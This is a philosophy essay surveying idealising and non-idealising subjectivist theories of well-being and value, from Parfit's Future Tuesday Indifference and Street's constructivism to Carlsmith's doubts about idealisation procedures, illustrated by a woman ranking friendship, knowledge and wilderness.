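Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can play two very different roles in a subjectivist theory. As Kelley explains, a theorist can say that what is good for a person depends on the values she *would* have if she were better informed. Alternatively, the theorist can say that it depends on the values she *actually* has, and that valuing something consists in having a certain attitude to it under ideal conditions. Dorsey prefers the second theory and takes the attitude to be the belief that the thing is good for oneself.

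A dry sugar cube is actually soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. In the same way, Ingrid could actually value friendship this morning because of what she would believe after considering it fully. Dorsey hasn't abandoned her actual values, so he doesn't have to explain why he would.

Some people will find it mysterious that Ingrid could have values that only an idealised version of her would recognise. Informed-preference theories in economics face a similar complaint, that they assume a rational agent is hidden inside each ordinary person. Fumagalli answers an "objection from inner rational agents" in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

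Dorsey also has to explain why his conditions belong in a definition of valuing. Kelley motivates them with two examples. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for him, but only because he expects fame and fortune. He would give up the belief if he knew what the job was like, so it seems wrong to say that he values being a philosopher. Dorsey therefore requires full consideration. Someone else may believe that being a philosopher is good for him but that none of a philosopher's activities are. Without a further condition, the theory would seem to imply that he both values and doesn't value being a philosopher, so Dorsey also requires coherence.

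This justifies coherence in a way Sobel's argument couldn't, but it leaves open how to achieve coherence. The second man could decide that the activities are good for him after all, or that being a philosopher isn't. Similarly, Ingrid might believe both that friendship matters more for her than wilderness and that each month in the hills does her more good than a month with her friends. She could give up either belief, and which one she gives up would determine whether friendship or wilderness ranks higher.

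Kelley objects to theories based on judgement with the story of Felicity. A seminar in graduate school convinces Felicity that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She then has a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and great skill as a pianist, and she dies peacefully at 85. If further reflection would not have changed her mind, Dorsey's theory implies that nothing after the seminar was good for her. It also implies that her later life was no better for her than a miserable person's life would be for someone who held the same opinion.

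On this theory, Felicity's idealised judgements are what make things good for her. This creates a problem for the natural response that Felicity was wrong and an ideal Felicity would have known better. A theorist who used the facts about her good to correct her idealised judgements would be treating them like the readings of an ordinary watch, which are accurate only if they match a time that doesn't depend on the watch.

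Even for people who do make such judgements, the theory faces a problem of circularity. Suppose friendship is good for Ingrid because she would judge it good for her. If the theory also explains what her judgement means, she is judging that she would judge that she would judge it good for her, and so on without end. A defender can reply that the theory explains only what makes the judgement true, just as chemistry explains what water is without explaining what people meant by "water" before chemistry existed. That stops the regress, but Ingrid still needs some basis for her judgement. She can base it on what friendship is like, but not on the fact that friendship is good for her, because that fact depends on what she would conclude. Theories based on desire avoid the difficulty, since she can want friendship without having any opinion about her own good. Work on circularity continues, including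 *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics* that also concerns alienation.

### Counting only what people actually want

Sobel describes a theory by Donald Hubin that avoids hypothetical desires. Hubin gives authority only to people's actual intrinsic desires, meaning their desires for things for their own sake. If a woman is disappointed by her marriage, Hubin would take this as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it, but wanted something else, perhaps companionship, and was mistaken about how to get it. Enoch replies that Hubin also counts some desires and not others, so he too needs to justify the difference. Hubin's theory allows people to correct their means but takes their ends as they are, so it cannot settle how much each of Ingrid's goals matters if she hasn't.

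Stricter actualists also count badly informed desires. On their view, marrying the sweetheart is good for the woman in one respect while she wants it, even though it will make her unhappy. They can still criticise her desire, since desires based on mistakes tend to lead to disappointment and she would do well to replace this one. They argue that anyone who overrides her desire to protect her from unhappiness ignores something that matters to her, and that the simplest explanation of why this is wrong is that getting what she wants is part of her good. Another explanation is that the decision is hers to make, whether or not the marriage would benefit her.

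A familiar argument for idealisation concerns people who live under oppression and stop wanting what they can't have. A theory that counts only their actual desires seems to imply that they are doing well once they get the little they have learned to want. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that such cases count against idealisation. On this view, it is a mistake to erase or replace these people's attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions such as autonomy. A subjectivist who doesn't idealise can still explain why their well-being involves more than satisfying those attitudes, and might say, for example, that new opportunities would give them new desires and more to enjoy. But that requires comparing a life with a few modest desires, all satisfied, to a life with many desires, some of them frustrated, and their present desires may not provide that comparison.

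Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, keeps the idea that acquaintance with a thing matters but rejects the idealised self. He asks why something a person doesn't actually desire, enjoy or think good should make her life go better just because she would want it if she were fully informed. A food she craves may disappoint her when she eats it, but a theory can allow for this by counting her attitude while eating it. More generally, he proposes that a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of then match what she values then. He requires awareness because someone who is unaware of her conditions may still be misinformed about them.

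Shogenji also avoids the suspicion that he chose his theory to fit verdicts he already accepted. He does not use intuitions about imagined cases to assess theories, because he doubts that anyone's intuitions provide special access to the truth about value. He instead judges a theory by whether it gives people good reasons to pursue their well-being and indicates effective ways to achieve it.

Subjectivists can easily give advice about how to get what one values. Shogenji claims that his theory can also give objective advice about what to value. On a theory of this form, Ingrid's life can go better because her circumstances change to match her values, or because her values change to match her circumstances. She might learn to put wilderness first as a warden, or knowledge first as a researcher. If she could expect a closer match in the reserve, she would have a reason to cultivate the warden's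 values, and this reason wouldn't assume that wilderness matters more than knowledge.

But the closeness of the match measures how well a life satisfies the values of the person living it, so it could favour values that are easy to satisfy. The life of someone who wanted little beyond food and sleep might match very closely. If Ingrid could expect an equally close match in both jobs, the comparison would give her no reason to put either goal first.

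## Coherent agents with strange ultimate goals, 1984 to 2026

Ingrid and her cousin want different things, but each can see the appeal of what the other wants. People whose goals seem bizarre or terrible to almost everyone else are a harder test for idealisation. If more information and greater coherence led these people to familiar goals, defenders of an idealising account could say that the original goals were mistaken. If not, the defenders seem to have no more ground for criticising those goals than for criticising Ingrid's. Rawls accepted this about his grass-counter, who harms nobody, but other philosophers have since come up with examples where it is harder to accept.

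### Pain on Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, the English philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) examined several theories on which a person's reasons depend on her present desires. On the simplest, no desire is irrational, and an act's rationality depends only on whether the person expects it to get her what she wants now. Parfit pointed out that on such a theory any act could be rational.

His most famous example is a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

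The man already knows the relevant facts, so more information would not change his preference. Carlsmith's Denny would give money to charity if he pictured the lives he could save, and vividly picturing the operation might similarly change the preferences of most real people with this man's attitude. But Parfit can stipulate that it has no effect on the man in his example. Parfit concluded that the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

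Parfit thought that the best theory of this kind, which he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, should allow that some desires are irrational and that others are rationally required. A person has a reason to fulfil a rationally required desire even if she doesn't have it. One requirement he considered, which the Tuesday man would fail to meet, is that everyone should care equally about all the parts of their own life, although this need not be their dominant concern.

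A theory like this can imply that the Tuesday man is irrational without ranking everybody's goals. Parfit believed that an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece, or a scientist's to make a fundamental discovery, is no less rational than the desire for one's own good. Ingrid could probably put any of her three goals first without being irrational.

### Agony that nobody wants to avoid yet

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit developed a more general argument against desire-based views. He imagined a person who knows she will be in agony later unless she acts now. She has no present desire to avoid the agony, and would have none even after deliberating with all the facts. On the usual desire-based view, she has no reason to prevent it. Parfit thought she obviously does, and that the view is therefore false.

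Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, gives the example of a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. He knows that he might fall and spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and truly doesn't care. Subjectivists disagree about whether he has a reason to be careful.

Sobel thinks the mountaineer already has a reason to avoid his future agony. On Sobel's account, being in agony involves wanting it to stop, so the mountaineer would certainly have a reason to avoid the pain once he was in it. Sobel adds a principle of rationality: if someone will later have a reason to get something, he now has a reason to make it easier to get. He compares this to the principle that people should take the means to their ends, which subjectivists have always accepted. He says neither principle adds new concerns, because each only directs existing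 ones to the right actions.

Shemmer objects that this reasoning is circular. The principle serves the mountaineer's present and future concerns, but the dispute is about whether his future concerns should count now. The principle also seems to have unacceptable implications. If a scholar expects to lose all his intellectual interests one day and care only about money, he would have to start helping his future self get rich, even if he sees nothing attractive in that life.

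It would be even harder for Ingrid to apply, because her future concerns depend on what she does now. If she becomes a warden, she will have strong reasons to protect the reserve, and if she takes the research post, she will have strong reasons to finish her experiments. She can't use those reasons to choose between the jobs without first deciding which future's reasons to count.

Shemmer holds that only present desires are basic sources of reasons, but he thinks people sometimes treat their future reasons as already having authority because they misjudge how much they care about things, especially when they are tempted or under social pressure. He describes Ilya, a 20-year-old who is planning a two-week road trip and expects his friends to urge him to drive too fast. Ilya will have plenty of time on the road to reconsider his views on speeding, but he knows that his judgement will be distorted.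 He therefore decides in advance to give his future reasons great weight, and protects this policy as a constitution protects a law. If changing a law takes two thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote counts for three quarters of what it otherwise would. Similarly, Ilya gives less weight to the desires he has while his friends are taunting him.

This seems to me a good account of much ordinary prudence, and it would give Ingrid a reason to distrust a sudden enthusiasm for solitude after a bad week in town. But the policy only protects concerns that a person already has. It gives the mountaineer no reason to be careful if he really doesn't care, and it gives the Tuesday man no reason to change, because his indifference isn't a passing distortion.

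Shemmer doubts that intuitions about such people are as uniform as Parfit and Sobel suppose, because people weigh their futures very differently and others don't usually call them irrational for it. This is a fair point about someone who gives next year half the weight of this one, but it is less convincing when someone gives no weight at all to agony that is certain to come.

### Caligula and the standpoint of one's own judgements

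The Tuesday man mainly harms himself, but in the 1990s Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs and never reasons badly. He pictures his victims' pain with perfect accuracy and enjoys it, so the vivid information that would make Denny more generous would make him crueller. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, but it is hard to see where Caligula's reasoning would turn him towards kindness.

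The American philosopher Sharon Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, and her theory implies that they are not making a mistake. She is a constructivist who explains truths about reasons in terms of what follows from an agent's own evaluative judgements. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Selim Berker's handout for a Harvard seminar, states her theory as the claim that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all that person's other judgements about reasons.

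Street begins her account of withstanding scrutiny with means and ends. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that flying is the only way to do it. According to Street, she can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street thinks that anyone who denied having a reason to fly would not really be judging that she had to get to Rome, so the conflict doesn't depend on an independent rule against combining the judgments. If flying is in fact the only way, the woman has a reason to get on a plane by her own standards, even if she doesn't know it. People can therefore be mistaken about their reasons even though no reasons exist independently of what people value.

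Judgements can also conflict. Berker describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, which she is fatally allergic to. On Street's theory, Beth's reasons depend on whichever judgement is more deeply hers. How deeply a judgement is hers depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it is to the centre of her web of judgements.

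This could give Ingrid a ranking of her terminal goals. If she holds her judgement about friendship more strongly than the others, and more of her life depends on it, friendship ranks first. But she might feel most strongly about wilderness although little else in her life depends on it, while a calmer commitment to knowledge underlies her career, her reading and her choice of friends. Street would then need a way to weigh how strongly Ingrid holds a judgement against how much of her life depends on it, and it is hard to see how one could follow from the nature of valuing.

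Berker argues that even the appeal to depth relies on an assumption about how people ought to resolve conflicts. Street replies that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that an agent should, in an important sense, be identified with her strongest and most central values. Berker answers that moving from facts about someone's identity to facts about her reasons requires a further normative intuition.

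He makes a similar point about the Rome example. Suppose Ingrid judges that her cousin has conclusive reason to get to Rome. If flying is the only way to get there, Ingrid is committed to thinking that her cousin has a reason to fly. But Ingrid's judgement doesn't give her cousin a reason to fly. The logic of judgements about reasons is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why Ingrid's judgements create reasons for herself but not for her cousin.

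I think Berker is right that Street needs an additional premise, that a person's reasons depend on her own values. A subjectivist would naturally accept it, but someone who thinks that Caligula has a reason to stop will reject it. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, presents five objections to the theory's supposed strengths, such as making no substantive normative assumptions. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) complain that constructivists have no clear account of what words such as "reason" and "ought" mean. Without one, it is difficult to say exactly what a set of values entails.

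### A fuller description of the Tuesday man

Street's 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" argues that the eccentrics seem less absurd when described in detail. She thinks most people react to the Tuesday man without working out what he would be like, and there are at least two possibilities.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he makes sure that nobody can cancel the operation, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to escape. This version is closer to Parfit's original description, but it puts the man in conflict with himself, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. The way the Monday agent treats the Tuesday agent may be what seems objectionable.

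In the other version, his attitude is the same every day of the week. During the operation he notices the pain but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He isn't suffering in the ordinary sense, so he can reasonably schedule his painful operations for Tuesdays.

Richard Chappell objects to this second version in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He calls the calm man Indy and points out that if Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Indy's preferences may therefore be about how pain feels to him rather than the day it occurs.

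Chappell proposes a cleaner case, in which Indy's psychology is the same every day and his indifference depends on the concept of Tuesday. If he wrongly thinks a Tuesday is a Wednesday, pain that day will be as terrible as ever. Chappell then offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine first convincing him that the Tuesday is a Wednesday. If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and he then seems as irrational as Parfit said. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane but was never indifferent to Tuesdays.

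Chappell's argument seems to me to show that the comparison with the monk changes the subject. But it doesn't identify the truly indifferent man's mistake, and Chappell rests his conclusion on intuition. According to Shemmer, Street explains the intuition by saying that people generalise too far from their own case, because nearly everyone cares about avoiding future agony and finds it hard to imagine not caring. This may be correct, but people would also share the intuition if Parfit were right, so the fact that it is widespread doesn't favour either side.

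Arguably, the man's mistake is to draw a line where there is no relevant difference. If he crossed the International Date Line, a pain he had been dreading might cease to matter to him. But Ingrid loves her own mountains more than equally beautiful ones elsewhere, and under a rule against such distinctions, her preference could be a mistake too. She could answer that she has a history with her mountains, while the man has no history with Tuesdays to explain his attitude. Most people will find that a good answer, but it assumes that a shared history is a good basis for caring about something, and the man might disagree.

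### Whether every agent must value humanity

Walden describes a dispute among constructivists about where correct judgements come from. Humean constructivists such as Street trace them to each person's contingent starting point. If neither that starting point nor the facts commit someone to avoiding a pain or relieving another person's suffering, Street sees no ground for saying they have a reason to do so. Kantian constructivists hope to derive some reasons from practical reason itself, which every agent shares. If they succeed, Caligula has made a mistake even from his own standpoint.

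The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* says that the approach appeals to people because it promises truths that are independent of their actual judgements and still have authority over them. The best-known attempt to keep this promise is Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so a desire gives someone a reason only if she endorses it.
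2. She decides what to endorse by consulting some conception of who she is, such as a friend, a scholar or a citizen.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything.
4. Her need for such an identity comes from her humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and act for reasons. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must therefore value her humanity.
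5. Reasons are essentially shareable, so she must value other people's humanity as well.

Ingrid could give up her identity as a scholar and live as a warden, but she couldn't stop needing some identity. If Korsgaard is right, caring about anything commits Ingrid to valuing the capacity that allows her to care. The same would be true of Caligula, and the last step of Korsgaard's argument would commit him to valuing his victims.

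The fourth step may rest on confusing a condition with a value. Caligula needs oxygen to torture people, but he doesn't have to value oxygen for its own sake. Similarly, he can rely on his capacity to act for reasons without treating it as an end. The last step is also difficult. Even if he values his own humanity, he might value it because it is his. He can also understand that his victims have reasons to escape without sharing those reasons.

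In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch raised an objection that also applies to other attempts to derive norms from agency. Suppose that someone must value humanity to count as an agent. Caligula could say that he doesn't care about being an agent in that sense, and that he is content to be a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except value humanity.

Korsgaard's defenders can reply that agency isn't optional. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. This seems to distinguish agency from chess, since a person who doesn't care about checkmate can stop playing. But someone forced to play chess for the rest of his life still might not care about winning. Similarly, the fact that Caligula can't avoid deliberating doesn't show that he must value whatever Korsgaard thinks deliberation requires.

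Her argument would do little to rank Ingrid's goals even if it succeeded, because none of Ingrid's three jobs involves treating people as worthless. It would put one value into everyone's ranking, perhaps above many others, but the agent's own commitments would still determine most of the order.

### A ranking that does not depend on agents

A realist can say that Caligula and the Tuesday man are wrong because suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. The New York Review of Books describes Parfit as believing that things are valuable whether or not anyone desires or values them. On this view, an ideal agent is like Enoch's first watch, which is useful because it detects something that doesn't depend on it. If Caligula's reflections lead him to cruelty, they have failed to detect what is valuable, however coherent he is.

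This answer has the great advantage of matching what nearly everyone believes about Caligula. In principle, it also removes the worry about different starting points, since people who start far apart are trying to discover the same ranking. But an ideal agent then needs the ability to recognise value as well as information and coherence, and it is hard to test for this ability without already knowing which things are valuable.

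The realist therefore has to explain how anyone detects independent values. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* reports Parfit's answer, that people can see they have a reason to avoid future agony just as they can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison is plausible for agony but less so for Ingrid's question, because intelligent people who have thought carefully about friendship and knowledge disagree about their relative weight, and nobody can prove an answer. A realist can reply that some comparisons have no answer, or that it is easier to know that a thing is good than exactly how good it is.

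In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street argued that evolution makes the problem worse. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, for example by favouring parents who cared for their children. If this influence had nothing to do with independent values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were even roughly correct. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who recognised what was truly valuable, but this claim seems unnecessary, because biologists can explain why caring for children spread without supposing that it is truly valuable.

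Realists have several replies. One is that evolution may have given people a general ability to reason, which they now use to discover truths about value, as they use it to discover mathematical truths that were of no use to their ancestors. This reply fails if reasoning about value only rearranges the attitudes that evolution supplied, as Street thinks it does.

### Rival words for what matters

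In the same 2006 paper, Street argues against a different kind of realist, who holds that words such as "good" pick out natural properties, much as "water" picks out a chemical substance. She imagines another community whose evaluative words pick out different properties. She says that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose sense of "good" was better.

Timothy Williamson replies to her in *Good as Usual* (2025). As Clarke-Doane explains the reply in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), the two communities are talking about different properties, so they don't contradict each other, and both can be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. One community's words might also mark a more natural distinction, just as a chemist's classification of substances is more natural than an alphabetical one.

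Clarke-Doane agrees with all of this but denies that it settles what to do. Suppose a person in some situation ought to kill one innocent to save five. The other community has a similar notion, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-Twin", and the person ought-Twin not to kill. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. It wouldn't help to say that people ought to do what they ought to do, because it is equally true that they ought-Twin to do what they ought-Twin to do.

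The naturalness of a distinction doesn't help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities have different words for "tasty", and one of the words happens to correspond to the presence of a chemical element. Nobody would conclude that the community using that word has better taste in food.

According to the argument, there could be a ranking of Ingrid's goals that is independent of her attitudes and puts friendship first. But there could also be a second ranking, equally independent of her attitudes, that puts wilderness first. Even if she knew everything about both, she would still have to decide which one to follow. Caligula could agree that torture is bad in everyone else's sense of the word "bad" and still be guided by his own sense of it.

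Clarke-Doane objects to the view, which some readers will share, that knowing what one ought to do, all things considered, settles what to do, so that one can't sensibly go on to ask whether to do it. If "settles" describes a fact, he says, that fact will have a counterpart too. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment ends deliberation, not the knowledge.

This doesn't give subjectivists an advantage over Williamson. It is also a fact that a fully informed Ingrid would put friendship first, and Ingrid can ask what to do about it. Clarke-Doane says his argument applies to any theory on which judgements about what one ought to do state facts. He exempts only theories on which such judgements are more like decisions.

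### Starting points and arbitrary choices

An idealising account that starts from each person's own attitudes gives different rankings to people whose starting attitudes differ enough. A defender can deny that this makes any of the rankings arbitrary. Nobody chose Ingrid's starting attitudes, as someone might choose the conditions that an ideal advisor has to meet. She also needs some evaluative attitudes to start from, because without any she would have nothing to reflect on. Giving everyone the same starting point would involve the kind of choice that critics call arbitrary.

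The accidental origin of an attitude matters most when the attitude is supposed to track an independent fact. If Ingrid learns that she believes in a medical treatment only because her home town does, she should worry, because the treatment either works or doesn't and her upbringing is poor evidence of which. Learning that she loves mountains because she grew up near them gives her no similar reason to worry if her love isn't supposed to track such a fact.

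Critics can reply that Ingrid asked her advisor which goal deserves to come first. If the answer is that friendship does, because reflection would preserve the priority she already gives it, she may feel that she has learned about her history and not about friendship. Reflection would also preserve Caligula's ranking, so passing this test doesn't show that a ranking is any good. By Smith's standard, Ingrid's ranking would be as arbitrary as the love of Leningrad, because she could explain it but couldn't justify it to someone who started with different priorities.

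Ingrid can still decide how to live even if the critic is right, since she doesn't need a ranking that would convince Caligula. But idealisation alone gives no basis for ranking his goals below hers, except from a standpoint like hers. His victims can still condemn and resist him for reasons of their own, as Street allows. How often this limit matters in practice depends on how far apart real people's starting points are, and we can't learn that from examples like Caligula.

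The Tuesday man is in one way a harder case for the defender, because he himself suffers from his ranking. On Monday his attitudes make the operation unimportant, and on Tuesday, in Parfit's version, they make it the worst thing in the world. A theory that accepts whatever starting point a person has must still specify which day's attitudes are the starting point. Street's remark that he is almost two agents explains why this is difficult, but he has only one body, which will undergo the operation on Tuesday.

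## Who chooses the idealisation: the regress of procedures, 2021 to 2025

To idealise the Tuesday man, a theorist first has to decide which day's attitudes to start from. Idealising anyone involves similar decisions. For Ingrid, the theorist has to settle what she learns and in what order, how she resolves conflicts between her goals, and when she stops reflecting. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks what could justify these decisions. He had treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about metaethics, but came to doubt that it could provide a single authoritative standard of value.

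The problem doesn't arise for an agent like Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote the goal of maximising paperclips into one part of its software. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check that the goal was still there. But idealisation would be nearly pointless, because anyone could learn Clippy's values by reading the code. Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such code. Ingrid has a jumble of feelings, habits and ambitions, and the idealisation has to turn them into a definite set of values. A theorist can't require the procedure to preserve her values, because on this theory her values are whatever the procedure produces.

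Some procedures are plainly unacceptable. Enough brainwashing or brain surgery could make a person want nothing except to eat bricks. A realist can object that these procedures make people worse at detecting what is valuable, much as a blow might damage Enoch's watch, but an idealising subjectivist needs a different reason to reject them.

### Insight and brainwashing

Surgery is easy to classify because it doesn't look like learning. Persuasion is harder. If a fiery orator convinces Ingrid that two plus two is five, she can find out that he misled her. She has no similar check if he convinces her, without lying, that wilderness matters more than friendship.

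One possible test for manipulation, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who could convince Ingrid of anything gives her little reason to trust the opinion he chose. But her love of her mountains also fails this test, since she would probably have loved whatever landscape she grew up in. And some manipulation passes it, because it works only with one particular message.

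In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on him. He regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but would see it as a revelation if he read it. A theorist who wants him to have full information has to decide whether that includes reading the novel, and the decision determines whether his idealised self is an altruist.

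Research on persuasion and behaviour offers other tests. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) discuss how artificial intelligence changes what people like, for example by recommending songs or videos. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form and about which ones they end up with. They cite Colburn's view that subliminal influence violates autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they have a preference, and Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

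These tests would exclude subliminal advertising, but probably not the novel, whose readers can know exactly what changed their minds and reflect on it for as long as they like. The tests also assume that autonomy and reflective choice matter. Most people will accept that, but a theorist who builds it into the idealisation has made a value judgement before the reflection begins.

### What full information leaves open

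Carlsmith considers three ways to select an idealisation procedure. A theorist could justify it without mentioning the agent's attitudes, by appealing to the agent's actual attitudes, or by appealing to the attitudes the agent would have after idealisation.

Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising procedure of the first kind. Once Ingrid knows everything, she has no reason to delay her decision in case she learns something new. If values don't exist independently of her, she has nothing left to discover, and the rest is up to her. Carlsmith finds this rationale attractive, but he wonders whether it justifies giving full information to someone who doesn't want it. He imagines a person with little interest in the truth who would, given the chance, alter his own mind to keep certain comforting beliefs for good. It isn't obvious that this person's values depend on what he would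 want if he knew everything.

He also doubts that the fully informed person would be recognisable. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors that compute something the actual Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. He would consider it a terrible mistake for Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead. Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become as alien to him as Clippy.

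Nobody deciding whether to put down a sick dog asks what the dog would want if it were vastly more intelligent. A defender of full information has to explain why the same question makes more sense about a person. One answer is that people, unlike dogs, often want to know what they would think if they understood more. But this answer relies on people's actual attitudes, so it doesn't justify the procedure independently of them. One commenter on the essay proposes trusting an improved self only while it stays within the range of human minds, because mental habits that work in familiar conditions may fail elsewhere. This seems sensible, but it gives up the requirement of full information.

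Even a perfectly informed Ingrid would have conflicts to resolve. Carlsmith points out that a Humean shouldn't expect more facts to tell her how to weigh friendship against knowledge. She also needs a method of weighing them, and the usual suggestion is reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith's example of Giovanni shows that this method doesn't always settle which belief to give up. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs. He would give up the third, but someone else might give up the second and donate the money, and both would then be consistent.

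A theorist could specify how to balance simple principles against intuitions about cases. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that the right balance might be whichever one works in subjects where there is a truth to find. On this view, if simplicity is a good guide in physics, Ingrid should value it in ethics too. Carlsmith asks why. Physicists may prefer simple theories because the truth in physics is often simple, but that reason doesn't carry over to Ingrid's goals if there is no independent truth about how they rank.

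### The order of Ingrid's experiences

Carlsmith also worries about path dependence. Someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move with her to Delaware, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If they had met somebody else first, they might have ended up with very different values. Full information wouldn't remove this problem if the order in which a person learned things still affected their values.

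A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose Ingrid begins with a weight of 0.40 on knowledge, 0.35 on friendship and 0.25 on wilderness. She then has a vivid experience of a goal, such as an exciting month in a laboratory or a month surrounded by her friends. Each experience halves all three weights and then adds 0.5 to the weight of the goal she experienced. (The numbers and the rule are invented for illustration.)

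| Stage | Knowledge | Friendship | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After knowledge | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| After knowledge, then friendship | 0.35 | 0.5875 | 0.0625 |
| After friendship | 0.20 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| After friendship, then knowledge | 0.60 | 0.3375 | 0.0625 |

Ingrid has the same two experiences in either order, but she ranks friendship first if the month with her friends comes last, and knowledge first if she ends in the laboratory. Adding a month in the reserve doesn't stop the ranking from depending on the order. After three experiences, one of each goal, her starting weights have shrunk to an eighth of their original size, while the experiences have added 0.5 to the last goal, 0.25 to the one before and 0.125 to the first. Her final ranking is therefore always the reverse of the order in which she had the experiences, so the six possible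 orders produce all six complete rankings.

Suppose instead that each experience doubles the weight of its own goal and leaves the others unchanged. After one experience of knowledge and one of friendship, the weights are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.25 (about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14 when scaled to sum to 1). The order of the experiences makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. But this rule also has a drawback. If Ingrid has one experience of each goal, all three weights double and their proportions stay the same, so she learns nothing from the experiences about how to rank the goals. If she has two months in the laboratory and one of everything else, knowledge gains weight relative to the other goals only because she spent more time on it.

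Whether the order matters depends on the rule by which experience changes her weights, and full information doesn't specify a rule. Psychologists might discover that the real Ingrid follows something like the first one. A theorist would then have to decide whether to keep this feature of her mind or correct it. Calling it a bias towards recent experience wouldn't justify correcting it, because a bias is normally a tendency to get things wrong, and if the procedure makes the ranking correct, there is nothing yet for the first rule to get wrong.

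### Letting the actual Ingrid decide

An obvious response is to let Ingrid choose the rule. Franklin and colleagues argue that the usual conditions of idealisation, such as rational reflection, full information and plenty of time, are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. Some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and the paper cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. For such a person, an ideal advisor who is always calm might be the wrong one. On this approach, if Ingrid trusts calm reflection more than strong feeling, her ideal self is calm because she wants it to be.

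This suits the subjectivist's idea that a person's good should depend on her. But Ingrid may be as undecided about procedures as about her goals. On some days she trusts what she feels in the mountains, and on others what she can defend in an argument with friends. Telling her to resolve this by the best procedure is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system.

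According to Carlsmith, people who favour this approach often seem to assume that a person already has an implicit plan for working out their values and only needs to carry it out. He doubts that most people have one. The procedure someone would set up might depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or which books they had read recently. If so, there may be no fact about which of these procedures expresses the plan and which depart from it.

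Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a theorem, cited by Franklin and colleagues, that an observer can't work out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without making some normative assumptions. If Ingrid turns down the research post, she may care more about her friends, or she may care more about knowledge and be bad at acting on it. Anyone who wants to extract a plan from what she does must first assume something about what counts as a mistake.

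Even if Ingrid has clear wishes about procedure, it is not obvious why they should outrank her other wishes. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with her wish not to want this, but, as with Lewis's second-order desires, being higher-order is not enough to give it authority. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This compromise is sensible, but it requires a way to weigh preferences at different levels against each other. Ingrid, who began by looking for weights for three goals, would now also need to weigh her opinions about those weights.

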